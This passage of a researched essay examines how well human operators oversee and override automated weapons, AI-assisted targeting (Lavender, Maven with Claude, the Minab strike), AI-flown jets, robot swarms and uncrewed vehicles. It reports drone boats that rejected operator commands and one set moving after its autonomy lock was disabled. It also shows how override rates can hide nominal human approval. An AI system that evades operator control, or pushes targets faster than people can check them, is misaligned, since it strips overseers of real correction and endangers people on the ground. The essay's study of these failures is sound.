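The mistake on Vincennes was close to a false override. Aegis never advised the captain against firing, so the crew did not reverse a machine decision, but they did reject its correct data in favour of their own mistaken reading. Making crews more sceptical of their displays, as the Army tried to do with Patriot after 2003, might have made this error more likely.

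### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. It didn't say whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft.

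Within days, unnamed sources told reporters that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. A former US Air Force pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* thought the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026), a commentary from the same week, considered a Kuwaiti Patriot the more likely cause, but later reporting has favoured the F/A-18 explanation.

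Neither government appears to have published a finding on the cause. In May, Air Force Times (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down the jets, in an article on a list of losses by the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers. The service draws on news accounts and official statements, so an attribution in its list isn't independent confirmation. The service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in September, cites an inspector general's report on equipment losses, but that report covers April to June, after the shootdown. Later that month, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still didn't fully explain the misidentification.

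If a fighter pilot did fire, the usual procedure offered two chances to avoid the mistake. According to the former US pilot, a pilot on an air defence mission first queries the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, moves in to identify it by sight. Even an F-15E with its transponder off wouldn't be a legitimate target without some sign of hostile intent. The pilot probably couldn't have corrected the mistake after launch, because short-range heat-seeking missiles generally guide themselves.

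New Lines Magazine asks whether IFF failed on all three jets or at the receiving end. If each transponder had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. A shared cause is much more plausible, such as wrong codes, a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment, or a query that nobody sent. The public evidence doesn't show what happened, so the case can't yet be classed as a failure of either human judgement or machine data.

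An even less clear case occurred on 4 December 2026, when a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it was unclear whether anything had hit it (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The Pentagon announced that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone counting such incidents will have to search for both terms.

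| Incident | Data from the equipment | Decision to fire | Chance to stop the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Mostly correct, poorly displayed | Crew misread altitude and identity | About 20 seconds |
| Gettysburg, first jet | IFF and Link 16 degraded; jet shown as "unknown" | Captain lacked information that others had | Probably too short |
| Gettysburg, second jet | Same faults | Ship fired again after the first mistake | Up to a minute before launch, and nobody used it |
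| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Reportedly a fighter pilot's | Probably none after launch |

### Would more automation have prevented these errors?

The Vincennes shootdown is the best argument for more automation. A simple program that compared successive altitude readings would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, whatever the crew expected to see. Software also has no watch changes and doesn't lose track of a number because the room is noisy. On this argument, a system that made the final decision, or could at least block a shot, would have saved 290 people.

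The same argument is much weaker for Gettysburg, because software there would have relied on the same faulty identification data. Suppose a ship tracks 1,000 objects, of which 900 are friendly aircraft and 100 are enemy missiles. When IFF works properly, 99% of the friendly aircraft reply, so the 109 objects that don't reply are nine friendly aircraft and the 100 missiles. Treating every object that doesn't reply as hostile would be right for 92% of them. If a fault cuts the reply rate to 50%, 550 objects don't reply, and 450 of them are friendly. The same rule would now be wrong for 82% of them.

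A program that assumed the IFF was working would make this mistake as a crew would, but faster and on every ship with the same software. This risk is more than theoretical, because the Navy said the IFF problem affected the whole Aegis fleet. A tired or distracted crew, by contrast, usually endangers only the aircraft near its own ship.

People can also use evidence that never passes through the combat system. A pilot can look at another aircraft, and a sailor can hear someone on the radio asking the ship to stop shooting. This is the best reason to keep a person making the decision, but it applies only when the evidence reaches that person. When the captain has only a display of the same data the software uses, human approval adds little protection against a false track.

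Incident counts aren't enough to tell whether people or machines do better. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and Gettysburg's mistaken shootdown was the most serious friendly-fire incident of that campaign. Patriot, which has an automatic mode, made two mistaken shots in 11 engagements in 2003. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 200 are attacks by the enemy and the 11 are engagements by the defender. Many Houthi drones also flew slowly enough to give a crew far more time than a ballistic missile would.

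Automation that could only block a shot would avoid some of the risk, since its mistakes couldn't destroy a friendly aircraft by themselves. The Mode 5 safeguard already works this way, and an altitude check could have done the same on Vincennes. Wrongly blocking a shot could still let a real missile through, so a captain would need a way to quickly override the block. On Gettysburg, a prominent warning that the IFF was failing would have been more useful, together with a rule against treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy while the warning was on.

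## Drones and AI-assisted targeting

Flight testers already use automation that can only block another machine. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can control it. In a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the school let AI programs fly the jet in mock dogfights against F-16s flown by humans. An automatic system could disconnect the AI, and so could safety pilots in the cockpit.

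### Safety pilots who never took over

The safety pilots didn't use the safety switch at any point in the AI-flown dogfights, although the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to an Air Force press release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) counts 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) places all 21 before the dogfights, so the total number of flights is uncertain.

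By the rule of three, 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate as high as one flight in seven. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of those flights, which weakens even that limit, because it assumes that the same system flew every time.

The count of zero pilot takeovers also excludes any times the jet's safety system disconnected the AI. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the jet's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip automatically disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and hands control to the safety pilot.

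The safety study *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a similar chain for a flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft near another. Software would switch away from the network first, the aircraft's own safety trips would come next, and the pilot would be the last line of safety. Few errors get past the first two layers to the pilot. A fielded aircraft that used the same AI without those layers would leave its operator more errors to catch.

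Later tests show that a count of takeovers can mislead. In autumn 2025, test pilot students flew about six sorties in which AI agents tried to dodge simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the crew took the controls once the agent had evaded the missile, been hit or exceeded its safety parameters. The first two are planned handovers, and only the third reflects badly on the AI. One agent rolled right and pushed the nose over in order to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A pilot who took over at that moment might have stopped a dangerous manoeuvre or a sound one that no human would have chosen.

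The Air Force used the dogfights to prepare for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Their supervisor won't be on board to feel an odd manoeuvre begin, will depend on a data link, and may have another aircraft to fly. The X-62A tests continue, and in April 2026 an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes that flight and a parallel test of rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but gives no intervention figures for either.

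### One commander and a hundred robots

In DARPA's OFFSET programme, one person directed a swarm of drones and ground robots through a mock town, with less attention to give each vehicle than two pilots watching a single aircraft. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team at the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days of data collection, the team fielded 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

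The commander wore a virtual reality headset and rarely steered robots individually. Instead, the commander ordered "tactics", such as surveying a building, and software could choose which robots carried them out. Much of each mission followed a plan written in advance, and the commander started its phases one by one. To intervene, the commander could stop a robot, send it back to the launch area or end a whole tactic. Because one button press could redirect a dozen robots, an override rate per command would differ greatly from a rate per robot.

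Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% showed overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. They conclude that one person can run a swarm of 100 robots on real missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a second team at the same exercise tried to put more than 150 vehicles under a single operator.

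The finding applies to unusual operators. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and they used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Colleagues watched the vehicles for safety and changed their batteries. The researchers couldn't measure visual workload because their eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so they used an average from an existing model. Most of a supervisor's work is visual, so an average could hide the moments when workload was highest.

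Workload is also a poor measure of the share of errors that commanders catch, because a commander who fails to notice that a robot has gone to the wrong building has less to do than one who notices and corrects it. Commanders were also temporarily unable to correct some robots, because the mobile network needed a line of sight and vehicles periodically lost contact.

Swarms in combat will also change size as robots fail or reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished, and then named its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. After an increase of eight or more, people were less accurate than if the number had stayed the same,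 and after a similar decrease they were more accurate.

Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than judging a target, and the participants weren't soldiers. Still, a trial that keeps the swarm the same size may overstate the catch rate of an operator who suddenly has to take over a colleague's drones.

### How a Ukrainian strike drone finishes its attack

Most drones in Ukraine need several people to operate them. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its camera, takes three to six people. They include a specialist who monitors the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage.

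All of that supervision depends on a radio link. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most drones crash or drift off course. *Terminal guidance* addresses this by letting the drone's computer fly the last part of the attack. A typical design works in three stages.

| Stage | What the drone does | How the pilot can stop the attack | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Sends video and follows the pilot's controls | Turn away | The attack usually fails |
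| Lock-on | Stores the appearance of the object the pilot selects | Decline to lock on, or select something else | Without a lock, the drone has nothing to follow |
| Final run | Finds the object in each new video frame and steers towards it | Cancel the lock or take back the controls | The drone carries on alone |

The pilot is in the loop at lock-on, which requires them to select a target. During the final run, the pilot is on the loop only while the link lasts.

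The link between pilot and drone is most likely to fail near the end of the flight. The signal weakens with distance, hills and buildings block it as the drone descends, and jammers tend to be close to valuable targets. To abort an attack, the pilot needs both a working video link to see a mistake and a working command link to stop the drone.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that locks on from 500 metres away will reach its target about 18 seconds later. If the link fails 200 metres out, the pilot can abort only during the first 11 seconds. In the last seven, the software might switch its lock from a tank to the truck beside it, or a civilian might walk into view, and nobody could call off the strike.

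Heavier jamming can make aborts rarer even if the pilots don't change. In a hypothetical example, the drone follows the wrong object in 5% of attacks, and pilots with a working link catch 80% of those errors and never abort a correct attack. If the link lasts long enough for an abort in 95% of attacks on a test range but only 40% at the front, pilots would abort about 38 of every 1,000 attacks on the range and 16 of every 1,000 at the front.

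| Per 1,000 attacks | Test range | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the pilot could still abort | 950 | 400 |
| Aborts | 38 | 16 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong objects attacked | 12 | 34 |

Aborts fall by more than half and the override rate stays at 4%, while the number of wrong objects attacked almost triples. To detect this, a drone unit would need to log when each link failed, so that it could distinguish pilots who watched clear video and decided to let the attack continue from those who saw only static and made no decision.

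Designers could make the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact with the pilot. That would restore a safe default, but it would also let a jammer defeat the attack, which terminal guidance is meant to prevent. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot can usually abort until the last moment.

A drone that chose its own target would also remove the human operator's decision to lock on. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and Russia has come closest with its V2U. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, CSIS describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

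### Interceptors and the case for speed

Ukraine also has to stop Russian drones. CSIS counted about 5,300 of the long-range Shahed type in October 2025, or 170 a day. One of Ukraine's weapons against them is Octopus, a drone that destroys other drones in the air. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes Octopus as designed to work without a person approving each intercept and compares it to the operator-supervised weapons in US policy.

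The claim about Octopus is best treated as unconfirmed, because the article cites no source for it and its description could fit two very different weapons. In one, an operator sends each interceptor after a particular radar track and leaves it to finish the chase, so the launch is the approval and the drone resembles a strike drone with terminal guidance. In the other, a crew activates a defended zone in which interceptors choose their own targets, much as Patriot does in automatic mode. Only the second removes the need to approve each intercept. The Cipher Brief also says that most systems still have an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy mainly for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming or collision avoidance.

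The case for letting such a weapon act by itself is the same regardless of how Octopus works. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval for every intercept can lead to more military and civilian deaths than supervised automation under rules set in advance. If 120 drones cross a defended area in ten minutes and six operators each need a minute to approve an intercept, they can approve only 60. The other 60 get through, however good the interceptors are. Automation that engaged all 120 and missed one in ten would let 12 through.

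A commander has to weigh those 48 extra drones stopped against the chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. That risk is real in Ukraine, where crews also hunt attack drones from helicopters and light aircraft. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the zone reduces the risk without slowing the defence, if everyone follows the plan. In 2003, an air defence battery shot down a friendly Tornado that planners had routed too close to it.

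Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of this case. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire at the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed to an enemy there. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, but wants people to keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, where a person at a window may be hanging out washing. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. A Shahed flying low over a city falls between these two settings.

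### When approval becomes nominal

Critics have a stronger case when software proposes targets on the ground and people approve each one before anyone fires. These people don't have to react to an incoming missile, but the software can produce targets faster than they can check them.

Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide which to attack. If a proper check took five minutes, checking every target would take 1,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 25 people. The Cipher Brief asks when such validation becomes a fiction, and proposes treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning, though very accurate software would also produce them.

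The best-known allegation that human approval was only nominal concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the person was male, even though the army reportedly knew from a sample of several hundred that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

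The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target. This conflicts with the anonymous officers' account of what the software did and how people reviewed its output. The figures come from those officers, not from published logs.

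If the officers' account is right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking only the target's sex would also have limited how many errors reviewers could catch. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong identifications in every 1,000 were women. Reviewers could then catch at most 20 errors and would approve the other 80. The officers could reject a target, but they had neither the time nor the instructions to find most of the mistakes. Their low override rate would then reflect policy more than deference to a machine.

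### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 relied heavily on software to select targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model working inside it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the time available to review each target depends on how many people shared the work.

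On that first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Two officials told The Intercept that a preliminary US military inquiry also found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon still hadn't published them by 23 October.

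In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The first reports suggested that AI was probably not the cause. Just Security says that the preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials thought AI was unlikely to be responsible. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack didn't necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools.

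Bloomberg's later account, as summarised by EconoTimes, gives Maven a larger role. According to Bloomberg, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included the site among its recommendations, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. This is compatible with a human cause, since software can repeat an old human mistake. However, Bloomberg relied on unnamed people involved in the review.

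Whether anyone could have stopped the strike is also disputed. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Los Angeles Times, cited by The Decoder, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the computer systems didn't share information. By these accounts, the final reviewers lacked the evidence they needed, as the captain of Gettysburg did when sailors' warnings didn't get through.

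The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a different failure. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If so, people had the chance to intervene and did not take it. Both accounts could be true, because those who bypassed the warnings may not have been those who approved the strike. An inquiry would need to establish who saw which warning and when.

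At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes people from advocacy groups, think tanks and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon. Their testimony presents the critics' case and can't replace the military's own findings about how it reviewed targets. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab. Even if he is right, that person may not have had the time and evidence to reject the target.

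Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the new checks remove outdated targets before reviewers see them, reviewers will reject fewer targets because fewer are outdated. They may also reject fewer because they begin to assume that every target on the list is sound.

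## Ground vehicles and uncrewed boats

Testers of self-driving vehicles count interventions more routinely than testers of weapons. The vehicle's computer can log each time a safety driver takes the wheel, and the odometer records the distance, so testers can calculate interventions per mile. California has required companies to report such counts for civilian cars since 2014. Military programmes usually announce distances and speeds but not how often somebody had to intervene.

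### RACER and the operator in the chase vehicle

RACER was a DARPA programme begun in 2021 to develop software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle across rough country without GPS or a prepared map. DARPA wanted the software to drive off-road at least as fast as a human driver (DARPA, 2022).

In March 2023, RACER vehicles drove with nobody aboard for the first time, in the Mojave Desert. DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 runs covering 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles an hour. Later that year, two teams completed over 30 runs and 150 miles in Texas, at up to 30 miles an hour, on terrain where they had not practised, according to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024).

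Programme manager Stuart Young said the teams had raised their speed in the Mojave while "reducing any interaction with the vehicle", and that the next phase aimed for higher speeds "at lower intervention rates". DARPA evidently tracked interventions, but neither announcement gives a count. Even if nobody intervened in the 246 miles, the true rate could be as high as one intervention every 82 miles, by the rule of three. DARPA reports the runs that teams completed but not how many they started.

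In the Mojave, a safety operator watched for trouble from a chase vehicle. Someone following behind may see a ditch later than a driver in the seat would, and can't feel the wheels start to slip. Moving the operator out of the vehicle could therefore reduce interventions even if the software doesn't improve.

*Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023), a study of off-road driving software, defines an intervention as a manual manoeuvre, such as a quick stop, that the standby operator must make because of a bad decision by the vehicle. The researchers also counted false ditches, where the software detected a ditch that didn't exist. The vehicle normally drove at 7 to 10 metres a second, but a safe speed for crossing a ditch was 1 to 3, so a false ditch could make it lose most of its speed. A safety operator has no reason to stop a vehicle for driving too carefully,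 but slowing down in view of an enemy could be a serious error.

### Trucks that follow a leader

The US Army's *leader-follower* trucks came closer to routine use. Soldiers drive the first truck, which leaves a trail of electronic position markers for the driverless trucks behind it. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes a year-long demonstration that began in September 2020 with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The company, which Johnson commanded, used its 60 trucks in a normal training cycle while a field team collected data.

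Army Times (2021) reports that soldiers rode along for at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles, and describes a typical convoy as one crewed truck and nine followers. Johnson and colleagues say the equipment could manage only four followers, with nine as a goal for the 2030s. Four is probably the better figure, since it comes partly from the unit's own commander.

If the convoy met an obstacle, a broken-down vehicle or an ambush, a driver could take over a truck, steer it around the problem and return it to the route. These takeovers aren't necessarily overrides, and their number would depend heavily on how many obstacles the exercise planners put in the road.

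Reports on other military truck tests also give the distance driven but not the number of interventions. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lockheed Martin Tests Autonomous System for Military Convoys* (2017) reports the mileage of an earlier convoy kit. Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* gives the total distance for several kinds of vehicle at the Army's Project Convergence exercise.

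| Test | Distance | Interventions announced with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin convoy kit, to 2017 | Over 55,000 miles | None |
| Leader-follower, Fort Polk, to 2021 | At least 2,000 miles | None |
| Project Convergence, several vehicles | Over 3,000 miles | None |
| RACER, Mojave Desert, March 2023 | 246 miles | None |
| RACER, Texas, late 2023 | Over 150 miles | None |

In 2021 the Army planned to equip six truck companies with leader-follower technology. Two years later it closed the programme and paid contractors to turn the robot trucks back into ordinary ones (Breaking Defense, *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions*, 2023). The system was therefore never fielded, so the trial can't be compared with regular service. The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics to automate its heavy trucks, and a unit is due to receive prototypes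 by mid-fiscal 2027 (Defense Daily, *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*).

### Armed robots that soldiers drove by hand

Robotic combat vehicles carry weapons, and soldiers control them from a crewed armoured vehicle nearby. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied soldiers using prototypes at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. There were four crews, each with a gunner and an operator who drove the robot. Each crew fought seven live-fire engagements, and the crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of the 28.

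Despite substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology. Operators rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at 26 out of 100, compared with 51 for gunners. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robot's autonomous capability at 1.4 and gunners rated it at 2.0. The gunners hadn't used the self-driving function, so Brewer and colleagues suspect that the operators influenced the gunners' opinion. If so, one crew member's bad experience could stop a whole crew from using a function.

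Because the soldiers at Fort Carson did so much by hand, a low override count there could have reflected disuse of the autonomous mode. Their caution may have been justified, since the systems were at an early stage, had technical faults and had a speed limit in autonomous mode.

Later tests showed how much human work the robots still needed. In July 2024, a cavalry unit planned to run four robots from two control vehicles but found that it needed a third. The Army had previously assumed five soldiers per control vehicle, so the third would raise the number of soldiers from 10 to 15, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). The Army also expected soldiers to steer early versions remotely. An intervention rate is almost useless for judging the machine when people do all the driving.

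### The controls soldiers want

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) summarises surveys that an Army laboratory gave soldiers at demonstrations and exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. One survey asked 88 soldiers to advise engineers building fully autonomous weapons. They most often asked for a weapon that was simple to use, was reliable and did not slow the unit down. Their comments also included "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me" and requests for kill switches, self-destruct devices, emergency stops and a display of the system's status.

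The soldiers wanted to control the weapon's lethal force without a burdensome procedure. These aims conflict, because approving a shot with one button press takes little effort but also makes it easy to approve without checking. The soldiers preferred joysticks and visual displays to voice commands, which they thought would work badly in the chaos of battle.

These are opinions about what a weapon should offer, so they can't show how often soldiers would use an emergency stop or whether they would press it at the right time. Mezzacappa listed override functions among the subjects the laboratory still planned to study.

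### Ordinary units in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary soldiers have since used some of these machines outside the developers' tests. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes how the 36th Engineer Brigade used a 12-ton RACER vehicle in October 2025 to carry a rocket-launched charge that clears a path through a minefield. In November, reconnaissance soldiers from the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment sent smaller RACER vehicles on long scouting missions while playing the enemy in a large exercise. DARPA says its vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in that autumn's tests and demonstrations, but it doesn't give the distance, the number of runs or a definition of an intervention, and its heading "No Babysitter Needed" is promotional.

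The Army had several more trials due in 2026:

- Three companies were to give soldiers self-driving infantry vehicles to evaluate in May (John (2025), in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*).
- At Fort Bragg in August, soldiers tested drones for crossing obstacles, in a project that also included autonomous trucks and a counter-drone turret that needed human authorisation to engage (Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*).
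- Two platoons of ground robots were due at the National Training Center between October and December, with a goal of one operator for every four robots (Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025)).

No intervention rates are public for these trials or for the two units that used RACER. Rates from the last of the three would be especially useful, because soldiers who supervise four robots instead of steering one will have machine decisions to override.

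### Navy drone boats that moved, stopped or collided

The public evidence on uncrewed boats comes mostly from accidents. Three that became public in 2025 involved US Navy tests, and operators' control failed in a different way in each.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a Law in Action blog post critical of Anduril, quotes this account from the Wall Street Journal. Four sailors criticised the company's representatives in a follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a sensible default for one faulty boat, but a group of idle boats at night is a hazard to others. Operators couldn't fix the problem from a console because the boats no longer accepted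 commands.

The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classes the company's test failures as a hazard rather than an incident because they caused no reported harm. A count of only damaging accidents would therefore miss the clearest public case of drone boats that didn't follow their operators' commands.

In June, a drone boat made by BlackSea suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant. According to a longer account reposted on the blog Isegoria, *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, investigators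 found that an operator on the dock had remotely disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode.

If that account is right, a human action removed the safeguard and the software then set the boat moving. The event lasted about three minutes, far longer than a Patriot crew usually has. But the captain, who could see the danger, was on the support boat, and the remote control was with someone on the dock. The tow needed someone who could both see the boat and stop its engine.

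Weeks later, off California, one drone boat ran at speed into another that was drifting without power. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters, in a report carried by Taiwan News, that a mix of software failures and human error caused both this collision and the capsizing, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. These breakdowns were between programs, so a stronger radio signal might not have helped. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment.

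The Navy hasn't published how many hours its drone boats spent at sea or how often operators stopped them safely, so the three events aren't enough to calculate an accident rate or the share of failures that operators caught.

### What California's disengagement reports measure

California has a much longer record. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counts a *disengagement* when a test car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed or safe operation requires it. Companies report their disengagements and test mileage every year.

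| Company and year | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2016 | 0.20 | 5,128 |
| Waymo, 2017 | 0.18 | 5,596 |
| Waymo, 2018 | 0.09 | Over 11,000 |
| Cruise, 2019 | 0.08 | 12,221 |
| Waymo, 2020 | 0.03 | About 30,000 |
| Waymo, 2021 | 0.13 | About 7,900 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 0.49 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 1.55 | 646 |

Waymo's disengagement rate fell by more than 80% between 2016 and 2020. The Robot Report's figures for 2016 and 2017 are too close to show an improvement. Waymo had only 63 disengagements in 2017, and chance could easily move a count that size by 16 either way. Automotive Fleet reports that the rate halved in 2018, a drop too large to be chance.

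Waymo's disengagement rate almost quadrupled in 2021. Waymo said this was because it had introduced a new vehicle, according to *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, techyes' copy of a Verge article. Nuro's rate more than tripled in 2025, according to DMV data published by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. New hardware, harder routes or more cautious drivers could each have caused these jumps, so neither proves that a company's software got worse.

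Comparisons between companies are weaker still. The Verge's coverage of the 2018 figures, copied in techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, warned that companies have a lot of leeway in what they report. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" for the same reason. Suppose two companies run identical cars that make ten dangerous mistakes and 90 odd but harmless manoeuvres every 100,000 miles. If one company's drivers take over only for danger, it will report 10,000 miles per disengagement, while a company whose more careful drivers take over whenever the car does something odd will report 1,000 and look ten times worse.

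California's DMV says its disengagement reports aren't designed for comparing companies, and they leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. Cruise's 2019 figure, from thevergetoday's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, therefore can't establish that its cars were better than Waymo's the year before. The companies have criticised the measure, though Claims Journal (2020) described it as the only standardised one available to the US public.

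### When the driver leaves the car

California test cars drove about 4.5 million miles in the 2024 reporting year, including 552,895 with no driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Companies no longer have to report disengagements for operations under a deployment permit, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The public record of disengagements therefore stops at the change from trials to service, where it would be most useful.

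A safety driver watches the road and decides when to take over, while a remote assistant typically waits for the car to send a question, such as whether the two left lanes are blocked, and clicks an answer. The car stays in autonomous mode, so nobody records a disengagement even though a person has changed what the car does.

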